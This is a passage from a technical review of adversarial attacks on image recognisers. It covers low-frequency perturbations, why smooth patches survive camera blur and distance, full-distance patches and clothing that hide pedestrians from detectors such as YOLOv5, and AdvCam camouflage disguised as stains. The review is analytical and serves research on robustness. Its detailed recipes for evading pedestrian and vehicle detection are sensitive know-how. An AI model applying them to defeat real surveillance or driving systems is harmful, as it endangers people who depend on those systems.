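Any restriction to 2,352 numbers makes a search smaller, so these results don't show whether low frequencies themselves matter. Sharma and colleagues tested this by comparing four restrictions of equal size, which kept the lowest frequencies, a middle band, the highest frequencies or a random selection. On images 299 pixels wide, they kept between 32 and 256 frequencies per axis. At 128, each restriction keeps about 18% of the coefficients.

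They tested gradient-based attacks on 1,000 images against an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on adversarial images. They also tested the four best defences from a 2017 competition, which denoise an image, randomly resize it, shift and rotate it, or smooth it before passing it to that network. The restriction to slow waves beat the other three in every setting. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and then enlarging it, gave the same trends, so the benefit does not depend on the DCT.

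Low-frequency perturbations also fooled the defended models far more often than unrestricted ones did, and about as often as they fooled undefended models. Against them, the competition's winning defence, a trained denoiser, added no protection to the network behind it. But no version of the attack succeeded when it had to both transfer to a defended model and produce one chosen label.

Restricting perturbations to low frequencies weakened a white-box attack on NASNet, an undefended network, and did not improve transfer between undefended networks. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the restriction exploits a weakness in the defences, which had learned to resist mostly high-frequency perturbations. This weakness seems to depend on large images. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, the attack's success rate against an adversarially trained network fell from 54.6% with all frequencies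 to 37.0% with 8 per axis and 26.5% with 4.

The gains that Guo and colleagues found on an undefended ResNet-50 are consistent with this result because their attacker had no gradients. Such an attacker has to guess, and a larger share of low-frequency guesses succeed. An attacker with gradients already knows a good direction, so a restriction can only remove options, which is why the restricted white-box attack in the table needed larger changes. Patch-makers usually have gradients, so the savings in queries matter little to them. The useful finding for a patch is that low-frequency patterns still work after processing that removes fine detail.

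### Newer networks

All of these targets were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small local filters. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which divide the image into square tiles and relate every tile to all the others. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They made adversarial images with no limit on frequency and changes of up to 8 out of 255, then filtered them to let progressively faster waves through.

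With only the lowest frequencies kept, the convolutional networks were almost equally accurate on clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images. As higher frequencies were added back, accuracy on the adversarial images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, so the attack depended on middle and high frequencies. For the transformers ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy was already 10 to 20 points at the lowest frequencies.

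This suggests that slow patterns suit transformers, but Chen and colleagues filtered finished attacks rather than optimising new ones within the slow band. They also used small images, for which Sharma's group found no benefit. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) offers a more direct test on ImageNet. Its attack uses only the model's predicted labels and changes the slow DCT waves within each tile. It did much better against transformers than another DCT-based attack, but older attacks beat it on some measures against ResNet-50 and VGG16. However, a pattern that varies slowly within each tile can still change abruptly where two tiles meet, so it need not be smooth as a whole.

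Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, found that restricting frequency can weaken a perturbation even when the target is not a transformer. They altered photographs so that face recognisers would fail to match them with other pictures of the same person. Removing the highest frequencies from ordinary perturbations made them survive JPEG compression better but weakened them when the images were not compressed.

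They instead generated the perturbation using a recogniser they had adversarially trained, because the gradients of such a network are already weighted towards low frequencies. They added a second recogniser with lighter training, which contributed middle frequencies. In a transfer attack on a recogniser built on the Swin transformer, with changes of up to 16 out of 255, their strongest existing attack succeeded on 16.7% of photograph pairs. Using the first recogniser raised this to 46.3%, and using both raised it to 79.5%.

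With the limit halved to 8, the three rates were 4.0%, 3.9% and 19.8%, so favouring low frequencies alone did not help when the changes had to be small. Adversarial training also alters a network in other ways, so frequency may not explain the whole improvement. The combined method succeeded against the commercial service Face++ in 70.2% of cases without compression and 69.6% after strong JPEG compression.

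### Slow changes are easier to see

People notice low-frequency perturbations more easily. Sharma and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to 16 out of 255 and judged perturbations with no frequency restriction imperceptible. Under the same limit, those restricted to 128 or fewer waves per axis were visible, although the images still clearly showed the same things. The limit on pixel change therefore does not measure what people see.

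*Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Deng and Karam, 2020) used a model of human vision to estimate the smallest noticeable change to each wave in a block of 8 × 8 pixels, for a viewer 60 cm from a screen. The threshold is 68.8 for the fastest pair of waves and only 6.3 for the most visible pair, which combines half a cycle along one axis with one and a half along the other. It rises for slower waves, to 24.5 for a single half-cycle, so the eye is most sensitive to fairly slow patterns rather than the very slowest.

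Visibility therefore also depends on distance. On the screen that Deng and Karam assumed, the fastest wave in the one-eighth band has about 2 cycles per degree of visual field, and sensitivity in their model peaks at about 5.4. The wave reaches that peak if the viewer steps back from 60 cm to about 1.6 m. By this estimate, faint blotches on a small picture would at first become easier to see as the viewer moves away.

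They used these thresholds to make universal perturbations, single patterns that work when added to almost any photograph. The limit on how much each wave could change was proportional to its threshold. Against ResNet-50, an ordinary universal perturbation with a limit of 10 out of 255 changed the label of 84.2% of the test photographs. Perturbations using only middle frequencies changed 84.9%, and those using both middle and high frequencies changed 91.7% and were nearly invisible. Patterns made on ResNet-152 changed an average of 57.2% of labels across five networks with the ordinary method and 75.0% with middle and high frequencies.

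Higher-frequency waves are therefore better for an attacker who wants an invisible change, but compression removes them. This conflict is less direct for a patch, because its colours are strong enough for people to see at any frequency.

### Patches shaped by frequency

Lei and colleagues wanted a patch that would still hide people who appear small in the picture. Shrinking a patch removes its high frequencies first. They converted their 950 × 950 pixel patch to a colour format that separates brightness from colour, multiplied its frequency spectrum by learned weights, and converted it back before pasting it onto people in photographs. They also used a TV penalty that compares each pixel with all eight of its neighbours. Their printed formula applies the weights to the pixels before the transform, which would make the transform pointless, but their text and diagram apply them to the spectrum.

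The table compares the success rates, in percent, of their patch and one from the earlier method of Thys and colleagues, optimised on the same detector. The earlier method's patch is listed first. Small people are less than 30% of the height of the picture, and large people more than 60%.

| Detector | Small people | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 83.0 → 87.2 | 92.5 → 96.4 | 97.0 → 96.8 |
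| RetinaNet | 73.0 → 75.6 | 80.9 → 85.9 | 90.1 → 90.4 |
| YOLOv4 | 53.3 → 57.1 | 56.1 → 62.2 | 70.5 → 70.4 |

All three detectors show the predicted pattern, with a gain for small and medium people and no real change for large ones. But the gains are modest and depend on careful tuning. Lei and colleagues applied the weights only during the first seven rounds of training on YOLOv3. With the weights on throughout, overall success was 88.0%, below the earlier patch's 91.1%. Without the colour conversion, it was 85.3%. They also chose the final patch by its score on the test images, which favours a method with more settings to adjust. YOLOv3 already missed 17.8% of people without any patch, so not all of the reported success is due to the patches.

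In a separate test, Lei and colleagues saved the patches as JPEG files and loaded them again. The weighted patch's rate fell from 93.7% to 88.0% and the earlier patch's from 91.2% to 83.6%. The four rates for the compressed weighted patch (overall, large, medium and small) are 88.03, 94.30, 90.88 and 77.70, almost identical to the 88.02, 94.29, 90.88 and 77.70 for the uncompressed patch with the weights on throughout. Two different experiments are unlikely to agree so closely, so one row may be a copying error. Lei and colleagues also compressed only the patch file, not a photograph of the patch, and did not print anything.

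Patches meant for printing rarely have a strict band limit. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, for example, relies on its smoothness penalty to suppress fine noise, and lists the patch's limited naturalness as a weakness. Other attacks work with frequencies but don't restrict them. *AdvLogo* (2024) makes patches with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. It optimises the Fourier transform of the starting noise, which represents the noise as a sum of waves, because changing the noise directly damaged the look of the patch. All frequencies remain available, so the finished picture can still have sharp detail.

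*Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) applies the idea to the outline of a patch. The attack describes the outline with a fixed number of Fourier terms, and fewer terms give a simpler shape. The researchers optimised the shape against YOLOv3, cut it from aluminium-foil insulation and filmed a person holding it while walking from 45 m to 15 m from an infrared camera. The detector missed that person in every trial but detected, with high confidence, a second person standing alongside without a patch. The second person held no foil, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the shape from the effect of holding a sheet of foil. The patch also isn't low-frequency in the usual sense, because the foil has a sharp edge however simple its outline is.

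## Why smooth patterns survive resampling and blur, and what they do not survive

In digital tests, smooth patterns survived software that strips out fine detail. A camera also strips out fine detail, and removes more the farther it is from the patch. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* that adversarial patterns commonly lose their effect at medium to long distances. Simple mathematics explains part of this loss and predicts which patterns should survive to the greatest distance.

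### What blur does to each frequency

Blur replaces each point of an image with a weighted average of the points around it. Suppose the neighbour $k$ pixels away has weight $w_k$, the weights are the same on both sides and they add up to 1. If the pattern is a row of stripes with $\nu$ cycles per pixel, the blurred version is

$$\sum_k w_k\cos\big(2\pi\nu(x+k)\big)=\Big[\sum_k w_k\cos(2\pi\nu k)\Big]\cos(2\pi\nu x)$$

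Blurring changes the stripes' contrast but not their position or width. With blur weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the contrast is multiplied by $(1+\cos 2\pi\nu)/2$, where $\nu$ is the stripes' frequency in cycles per pixel. Stripes at 0.05 cycles per pixel keep 98% of their contrast. One-pixel stripes, at 0.5 cycles per pixel, keep none, because every pixel becomes an equal mixture of dark and light.

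A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the amplitude of a wave with frequency $\nu$, in cycles per pixel, by $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2\nu^2)$. A patch is a sum of such waves, and the blur scales each one separately.

Cheng and colleagues describe how a digital camera usually blurs light twice before recording it. A filter in front of the chip mixes neighbouring rays, and then each sensor averages the light that falls on its small square.

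### What a pixel grid cannot carry

The camera keeps one value per pixel, so no photograph can carry more than 0.5 cycles per pixel. Finer stripes appear as coarser ones. For example, the camera records stripes of 0.64 cycles per pixel as stripes of 0.36, because $\cos(2\pi\cdot0.64x)$ and $\cos(2\pi\cdot0.36x)$ are equal at whole-number positions $x$, where the two angles add up to a whole number of turns. This effect, called aliasing, produces the false ripples in photographs of finely woven cloth. The filter in front of the chip is meant to blur such stripes away before the sensors sample them.

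If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 1 m wide and 1 m away spans 1,000 pixels in the photograph. A patch 40 cm wide then spans $1000\times0.4/2=200$ pixels at 2 m, 40 at 10 m and 20 at 20 m. Each cycle of the pattern needs at least two pixels, so the photograph can show at most 100, 20 and 10 cycles across the patch at those distances.

A design 256 pixels wide whose pixels alternate between dark and light has 128 cycles. Even at 2 m, that is 0.64 cycles per camera pixel, so the camera loses the pattern. If the camera had no anti-aliasing filter, averaging within each camera pixel would still leave about 45% of the contrast, and the photograph would show 72 false cycles instead of 128.

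The table gives the contrast that remains after a Gaussian blur of 1 pixel. A dash marks patterns beyond the limit of the grid.

| Cycles per patch | At 2 m | At 10 m | At 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 4 | 99% | 82% | 45% |
| 16 | 88% | 4% | – |
| 64 | 13% | – | – |
| 128 | – | – | – |

Doubling the distance doubles the frequency in camera pixels, which multiplies the exponent by four. The fraction that survives is therefore raised to the fourth power, so 0.82 falls to $0.82^4\approx0.45$. A pattern can therefore look almost intact at one distance and be much weaker at twice that distance.

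The loss of resolution also leaves the attacker fewer values to control in the photograph. The 256-pixel design has 196,608 adjustable numbers, but the photograph taken at 20 m has only $20\times20\times3=1{,}200$ values for the whole patch.

Phones partly reverse the blur by sharpening their pictures. One sharpening filter in the camera model of Cheng and colleagues multiplies each pixel by 5 and subtracts its four neighbours, which multiplies the contrast of vertical stripes by $3-2\cos(2\pi\nu)$. At $\nu = 0.4$ cycles per pixel (16 cycles at 10 m), this factor is 4.6, which raises the surviving contrast from 4% to about 20%. The model then blurs the image again, so the net gain is smaller. Sharpening also amplifies noise, and it cannot restore stripes that the pixel grid never recorded.

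### Misplacement

A printed design never lines up exactly with the camera's pixel grid. If a wave shifts by $s$ pixels, the change at each point is

$$\cos\big(2\pi\nu(x+s)\big)-\cos(2\pi\nu x)=-2\sin(\pi\nu s)\,\sin\big(2\pi\nu(x+s/2)\big)$$

so the largest change is $2\sin(\pi\nu s)$ times the wave's amplitude. A half-pixel shift changes a pattern of 0.05 cycles per pixel by 16% of its amplitude and one of 0.5 cycles per pixel by 141%. After a shift of a whole pixel, the slow pattern has changed by 31%, while the fast one has turned into its negative, with black where white should be.

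This supports the reason Wei, Guo and colleagues gave for smoothing their face patches, which was to make them tolerate small errors in position. However, the formula measures changes in pixels, and the effect on the attack also depends on the network. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it may tolerate some shifts that cause large pixel changes.

### Resizing tests

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, attacked versions of Faster R-CNN that detect vehicles from above. On a satellite image, their digital patch caused many false detections and suppressed real ones. When they rescaled either the patch or the background to 89.5% of its size, the effect disappeared. They tried six resizing methods and showed the result for the one that did the least damage.

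Lost detail is unlikely to be the main cause. Shrinking a 160-pixel patch to 89.5% leaves 143 pixels, which can still carry 71 of the original 80 cycles. But it also makes every feature a tenth narrower and moves the patch's edges about 8 pixels towards its centre. By the formula above, a displacement of that size should cause large changes even in fairly slow waves. The patch probably depended on features of one exact size. Hartnett and colleagues describe an objective with no smoothness penalty, and they show the effect on an example image without giving a success rate. The test therefore shows how fragile a patch can be, but not whether a smoother one would have survived the shrinking.

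They also filmed printed patches from a drone, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 m), while a Jeep carried one on its roof through the Californian desert. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, although close-up phone pictures of the same prints still caused false detections. At the focal length in the example above, their 4-foot-wide patch would be 10 pixels across from that height and carry at most 5 cycles. The prints were also much smaller than the digital patches. At the resolution of the satellite images used for training, a 160-pixel patch covers 48 m of ground, about 40 times the width of the print. Adding random resizing by factors between 0.5 and 2 to the optimisation did not help.

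Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, included a total-variation term. He tiled a small square element over a whole shirt, optimised it against YOLOv2 and filmed one wearer from 2 m. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 89% of about 200 frames, compared with none when the shirt had a checkerboard. He then degraded the frames and ran the detector again.

| Treatment of the frames | Success rate on YOLOv2 |
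|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 83% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 82% |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 74% |
| Resized to half the width and height | 79% |
| Resized to a quarter | 7% |

The pattern withstood heavy compression and half resolution, but not quarter resolution. The printed elements were 8 cm wide, or 40 pixels at 2 m with the example's focal length. Each element can hold at most 10 cycles at half resolution and 5 at quarter resolution. This fits the sampling argument if the attack needed detail of roughly 5 to 10 cycles per element.

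The detector's own resizing may also contribute. YOLOv2 commonly runs on images 416 or 608 pixels wide, so it discards much of the detail in a 1,920-pixel frame. Shrinking the frame to 960 pixels first may lose little more, but shrinking it to 480 may leave less detail than the network can use. Niederhut suggests that resizing smoothed over locally important information, or that the video software shrank the frames differently from the image library used elsewhere in the pipeline.

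He also printed three clothing patterns copied from other researchers' papers, and none of them hid the wearer. He suggests that the papers may have contained reduced versions of the images, so the copies had lost detail before he printed them. Errors in size and placement could also have caused the failures.

### The Full Distance Attack

A smoothness penalty discourages fine detail at every distance, regardless of what the camera will record. Earlier attacks simulated distance only by shrinking the patch to match the size of a distant person, and the results differed more from real photographs as distance grew. Cheng and colleagues instead simulated the photograph at each distance and optimised the pattern through that simulation.

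Their distant image converter applies three changes in order. The first is haze. At distance $d$, air scatters away some of the light from an object and adds light from the sky:

$$I_d=I\,e^{-\beta d}+S\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

Here $I$ is the close-up image, $S$ the colour of the sky and $\beta$ a rate that depends on the air. The second change simulates the camera. It averages the image over small circles, as the anti-aliasing filter does, and then over the square area of each sensor while reducing the number of pixels. The width of both blurs, measured in pixels of the original image, is proportional to the distance. Blurring comes before shrinking because the reverse order would introduce aliasing that a real camera avoids. The third change simulates the phone's adjustments to brightness, saturation, sharpness, exposure, contrast, highlights, vibrance and colour temperature.

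To fit the converter's 15 adjustable numbers, Cheng and colleagues printed 45 images, photographed them at seven distances from 4 to 40 m over five days, and minimised the difference between the real and simulated pictures. On nine other images, the converter's error stayed near 0.11 at every distance, while the error of plain shrinking rose with distance, from about 0.11 to 0.16. Removing the phone's adjustments from the converter raised its average error to 0.12, removing the camera blur as well raised it to 0.13, and removing the haze too raised it to 0.14. By this measure, colour changes matter as much as blur, and a smooth pattern helps only with blur.

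### Why near and far views conflict

Even with the converter, the optimiser did not find a pattern that worked at every distance. Cheng and colleagues ran it twice with identical settings but different starting patterns. One of the resulting patches worked better nearby and the other far away, and their average success rates in simulation were only 56% and 43%.

They attribute the conflict to the low-frequency part of the pattern. Up close, both broad shapes and fine texture can contribute to the attack, but at long range only the broad shapes remain. If the two ranges need different broad shapes, one pattern cannot supply both. The experiment shows that the conflict exists but does not isolate this cause, which they call a conjecture.

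Their remedy has two parts, both of which reserve the slow waves for long distances and leave fine detail to do the work nearby. When they optimise for close views, they cut smaller pieces from the pattern and paste these at a smaller size, which makes it harder for those views to alter the overall design. They also split the optimisation into two stages. The first uses mostly distant images and produces a pattern $P_1$. The second uses mostly close images and adds a penalty for changing the slow part:

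$$L=L_{\text{attack}}+\sum_b \sigma_b\,\lVert G_b(P_1)-G_b(P)\rVert_2$$

Here $P$ is the pattern under optimisation, $G_b$ is a Gaussian blur of a given width, and $\sigma_b$ is the weight on that blur. Changes that disappear when blurred are not penalised, so the second stage can add texture freely. In simulation, the full method reached an average success rate of 73%. Removing the smaller pieces lowered the rate to 66%, and also removing the two stages lowered it to 56%.

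### What happened outdoors

In the physical test, people held a 72 × 50 cm print while a phone photographed them at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 m. Each rate below is the share of people YOLOv5 failed to detect, averaged over the distances and three trials with different people and places.

| Patch | Average success rate on YOLOv5 |
|---|---|
| Random coloured blocks | 5% |
| Naturalistic Adversarial Patch | 19% |
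| Full-distance method without converter or remedy | 22% |
| T-SEA, an attack designed to transfer between detectors | 42% |
| With the converter only | 65% |
| With the converter and the two-part remedy | 74% |

Most of the improvement came from simulating the photograph correctly. When Cheng and colleagues tripled the random changes to colour and noise in an earlier T-shirt attack, its success rate fell from 22% to 10%, and at ten times the strength it was 8%. Making the usual random transformations larger apparently cannot replace the converter's simulation of a specific blur that grows with distance.

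Another test, at distances absent from the main experiment, shows how uneven the result is.

| Distance | Full-distance patch | Random patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 m | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 21 m | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 m | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| 38 m | 73% | 1% | 2% |
| 45 m | 65% | 20% | 29% |
| 50 m | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Cheng and colleagues report an average of 76%, but this includes the last row, at 50 m, which is uninformative because YOLOv5 misses nearly everyone at that distance whether or not they hold a patch. Over the six distances up to 38 m, the average is about 74%. The patch was weakest nearby, where the camera records the most detail, so the remedy reduced the conflict but did not remove it.

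The same pattern fared worse on most other detectors. It succeeded 63% of the time on Deformable DETR, which uses a transformer, but between 26% and 49% on the other five. A pattern optimised on two versions of Mask R-CNN together reached at least 75% on every detector it was not optimised against.

Cheng and colleagues also printed patterns on clothing. From the front and back, the clothes hid wearers from YOLOv5 in 76% of cases, compared with 37% for TCA, an earlier pattern designed to work from every side. A person counted as missed unless a detection box overlapped their true box by at least half. When any overlap counted as a detection, the rate for the new clothes fell to 38%, because YOLOv5 drew small boxes around human-like shapes in the print. The same change lowered the rate by only 3 points for Deformable DETR and 6 points for RetinaNet with a transformer backbone.

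### Distance tests since 2025

Patches also weakened with distance in later tests, though most of these tests covered a much shorter range. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used 540 frames of a printed patch, taken with a phone, and reports that the detector's average precision under attack rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved from 0 to 9 m away. The attack in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* worked best when the camera was 1 to 1.5 m from the wearer, which is close for a surveillance camera or a car.

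Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, argue that patches weaken when software or distance changes their size because interpolation mixes neighbouring colours. They build the patch from superpixels, which are irregular cells of one flat colour each. At every step, the optimiser groups similar neighbouring pixels into cells, and the gradient adjusts both the colours and the borders. The borders are sharp, but blur changes only a thin band around them and doesn't affect the middle of a large cell.

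In digital tests against YOLOv2, patches with fewer than about 1,000 cells were ineffective. Performance improved sharply at around 1,000 cells and then levelled off. A patch with 1,000 cells is about 32 cells across, enough for roughly 16 cycles. In the worked example, a 16-cycle pattern keeps 88% of its contrast at 2 m but only 4% at 10 m. The comparison is rough, because irregular cells with sharp borders are not waves, but it suggests that an attack can need detail about as fine as the detail lost with distance.

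Bagley and colleagues showed each patch on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, which kept its size and position exactly the same, and filmed it from 2 to 9 m. Their patches generally lowered YOLOv2's detection score more than the patch of Thys and colleagues did. All the optimised patches tended to weaken with distance, but with large, irregular jumps that a smoothly varying blur factor does not predict. Bagley and colleagues suspect that imaging losses and ambient light are the cause. They did not report their physical tests on other detectors because the results were too poor.

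Distance also matters in digital tests, because a detector usually shrinks a large photograph to a fixed size. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, found that patches trained on pictures about 600 pixels wide work less well on driving images of 1,200 pixels or more, where pedestrians fill less of the frame. They therefore padded half of the training pictures to 1,920 × 1,920 pixels, so that people stayed the same size in pixels but filled less of the image. They also changed the loss to suppress both the confidence and the position of detection boxes.

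For patches trained on YOLOv2, the average success rate over seven driving datasets rose from 35.9% with T-SEA to 47.7% with padding and a new loss. An image counts as a success only if at least one pedestrian has no detection box touching them. Because both changes were made together, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from padding.

Large enough patches can still work from far away. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed total-variation-smoothed patches 119 cm long, put them on car roofs and filmed them from about 40 and 60 m up. They divided YOLOv3's average objectness score with the patch by its score without one, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. From 40 m, the ratio was between 0.20 and 0.34. From 60 m, it was 0.21 in one shaded test and 0.51 and 0.75 in two sunlit ones.

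This result is much better than the complete failure over the desert, but the geometry was also more favourable. With the example's focal length, these patches would be about 30 pixels long from 40 m and 20 from 60 m, compared with 10 for the patch on the Jeep. The two studies also used different detectors, losses, cameras and landscapes, so the difference in results does not show how much smoothing helped. Covering the roof also reduces detection by itself. In Woo and Lee's digital test, a roof patch of random pixels lowered YOLOv3's mean AP from 56.2 to 20.0, and the optimised patch lowered it to 6.0.

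### Colour, glare, folds and occlusion

A smooth pattern has an advantage only against disturbances that act on fine detail. In the equation for haze, the difference between any two points of a patch shrinks by the same factor, $e^{-\beta d}$, however far apart they are, so a broad blob loses the same fraction of its contrast as a one-pixel stripe. A printer's colour errors, which contributed to the large print-and-scan error that Sharif and colleagues measured, also shift flat areas as much as detailed ones. Training through a simulation of the colour changes can help, but a smoothness penalty cannot.

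Bright light can do more damage because the pattern is lost at every frequency where glare makes the camera record pure white. Glare was visible on the Jeep in the desert test, and *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that the printed patch weakened as the light grew stronger. Woo and Lee's sunlit tests from 60 m also suggest that bright light weakens attacks. From 40 m, however, one car's ratio was 0.25 in both sun and shade, so sunlight does not always have this effect.

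Simulating bad conditions during optimisation also gives mixed evidence. Woo and Lee added brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog and autumn colours, and concluded that these do not improve the patches because the detector's objectness scores fell less with the weather-trained patches. Measured by YOLOv3's mean AP on ordinary test images, however, weather training made the attack stronger in all three layouts, for example lowering mean AP from 6.0 to 4.1 for the roof patch.

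Folds also misplace parts of the pattern, so the misplacement formula applies, but the distances are much larger than half a pixel. Suppose a crease displaces part of the 40 cm patch by 2 cm, a twentieth of its width. A pattern with 1 cycle per patch changes by 31% of its amplitude there, and one with 4 cycles changes by 118%. These figures are the same at any camera distance, because the pattern and the displacement scale together. Only very broad shapes survive a crease of this size. According to Niederhut, the adversarial T-shirt's designers credited its success to including a model of how cloth deforms in the optimisation.

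Viewing the patch from the side also compresses it. At 45°, its width in the photograph falls to 71% of its frontal width, and a pattern with 4 cycles across the patch keeps 67% of its contrast at 10 m instead of 82%. Smoothness helps because compression raises the pattern's frequency in the image. Bagley and colleagues expected the attack to weaken steadily as the camera moved to either side, but found this only roughly true.

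Occlusion hides the broad shapes in the covered part of a pattern along with the fine ones. Dust and trees, for example, hid parts of the Jeep and its patch.

### Is it the camera or the network?

A rival explanation is that networks are more sensitive to low frequencies, so a smooth pattern would work better even with a perfect camera. Some of the earlier evidence fits this. Random low-frequency noise changed more of ResNet-50's labels than full-spectrum noise did, and the lowest frequencies already reduced the accuracy of vision transformers.

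Other results suggest it is not a general rule. Sharma and colleagues found that restricting an attack to low frequencies weakened it against undefended convolutional networks. Singh and colleagues made a more direct comparison, in which an ordinary total-variation penalty lowered digital success but raised the share of digitally successful attacks that survived printing. This is what one would expect if the benefit came from the camera and printer. Bagley and colleagues found almost no difference in YOLOv2's scores with and without a total-variation penalty in digital tests, but this is weak evidence either way. Their patches already consisted of flat cells, so the penalty had little roughness to remove.

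The two explanations also refer to different frequencies. A printed pattern has a fixed number of cycles per patch, but the number of cycles per pixel in the network's input depends on distance. If a detector were most sensitive to 0.05 cycles per pixel, the best pattern in the worked example would have 10 cycles per patch at 2 m, 2 at 10 m and 1 at 20 m. No single smooth print could be best at all three distances, which would produce the kind of conflict between near and far views that Cheng and colleagues encountered. The network's sensitivity may therefore help determine which broad shapes work at a given distance, while the camera determines how much of the pattern survives.

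To separate the two effects, an experimenter could make a smooth and a rough patch that are equally strong in digital images, print both at the same size and photograph them over a range of distances. If the camera is responsible, the rough patch should stop working at a shorter distance. Singh and colleagues came closest to this experiment, but they did not vary the distance systematically.

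## Style transfer, reference images and camouflage patterns

A smooth pattern can reach the camera intact and still look strange, because smoothness does not determine what the pattern depicts. An attacker who wants it to look like a stain, a cartoon dog or army camouflage has to specify that look, either by adding a loss term that measures how far the pattern is from it or by building the pattern from parts that can only produce it.

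### Style as correlations between features

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) does this through the loss. Its method, AdvCam, uses neural style transfer, which keeps the layout of one photograph but repaints it in the colours and textures of another. The attacker supplies a photograph of the object, a style image (such as a picture of stains or snow) and a mask marking the area to change.

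To measure style, AdvCam runs both images through an image classifier. Each layer of the network has many filters, and each filter responds wherever a certain feature appears, such as a colour or a kind of texture. If $F_{i,k}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$, the layer's Gram matrix has the entries

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{i,k}F_{j,k}$$

An entry of the Gram matrix is large if two filters respond strongly in the same places. Suppose a filter for brown and a filter for roughness both have the responses 1, 1, 0, 0 at four positions. Their entry is 2. If only the roughness moved to the other two positions, the entry would be 0, but if the brown moved there too, it would still be 2. The matrix therefore records that the brown areas are rough, but not where they are.

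The style loss compares the Gram matrices of the style image $x^s$ and the altered photograph $x'$ at every convolutional layer $l$:

$$L_s=\sum_l\big\lVert G_l(x^s)-G_l(x')\big\rVert_2^2$$

A content loss $L_c$ compares the filter responses of the original and altered photographs position by position. It uses only the deeper layers, which respond to larger structures, so a stained stop sign keeps its shape and lettering. The attacker can leave this loss out if the masked area contains nothing recognisable. The smoothness loss $L_m$ is the square-root form of total variation. The printed formula subtracts neighbouring pixels of the original photograph from pixels of the altered one, which is presumably a mistake.

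The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label a higher probability and the true label a lower one. The total is

$$L=(L_s+L_c+L_m)+\lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

with $\lambda$ between 1,000 and 10,000.

At each step, the program rotates, resizes and recolours the current image, places it on a random background, and runs the result through the classifier to get the adversarial loss. It also runs the image through a feature extractor, which can be a different network, to get the style and content losses. It then takes a small gradient step on the total loss and resets every pixel outside the mask to its original value. The published objective uses the transformation on which the attack does worst, whereas EOT averages over transformations.

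The two main losses conflict less than one might expect, because the style loss does not depend on where a stain lies in the masked area, so the adversarial gradient can determine the stain's position and outline.

### What AdvCam achieved

Duan and colleagues made their images using one VGG-19 classifier and tested them on another with separately trained weights, a mild form of transfer attack. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, raising $\lambda$ increased the success rate by up to 20%, and enlarging the altered area from 40 × 40 to 120 × 120 pixels increased it by up to 40%.

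They then tried to make the classifier give each of 150 photographs one chosen wrong label. AdvCam produced 122 working images (81%). PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps and here could change each pixel by at most 16 out of 255, produced 132 (88%), and a sticker like Brown and colleagues' produced 101 (67%). The comparison was uneven because AdvCam could raise $\lambda$ until the attack worked, and the sticker had to fit in a circle inside the object.

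For the human study, Duan and colleagues showed only the successful adversarial images, one at a time, to 130 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The participants gave 1,953 answers in all, choosing between "natural and realistic" and "not natural or realistic".

| Method | Judged natural and realistic |
|---|---|
| AdvCam | 80.7% |
| PGD, at most 16 out of 255 per pixel | 77.3% |
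| Adversarial sticker | 19.0% |

With roughly 650 answers per method, the small gap between AdvCam and PGD could be chance, but both differ from the sticker by more than chance would explain. The study included no unaltered photographs, so it does not show how often people accept an ordinary picture. Duan and colleagues also took each style image from the same category as the photograph, so a backpack took on the texture of another backpack. This is an easy case, and the result may not carry over to stains on a road sign.

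To test AdvCam physically, Duan and colleagues printed their patterns on A3 or A4 paper and took 20 photographs from various angles and distances. The classifier labelled a wood texture on a tree as a street sign, a jersey with an altered Pikachu logo as an Irish terrier, and traffic signs with three styles of stain as a barbershop. PGD worked on the tree only with conspicuous pixel changes of up to 128 out of 255, and it failed on the jersey at every strength they tried. They show only examples and give no physical success rate, so it is unclear how reliably AdvCam works in print.

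An attack can be disguised largely by the choice of which region to alter. In digital examples, an altered price tag made a classifier label a revolver as toilet tissue, and altered posters on a wall made it label the minivan parked in front as a traffic light. Duan and colleagues described having to choose the region and style by hand as a limitation, and hoped to automate the choice with software that divides the scene into objects.

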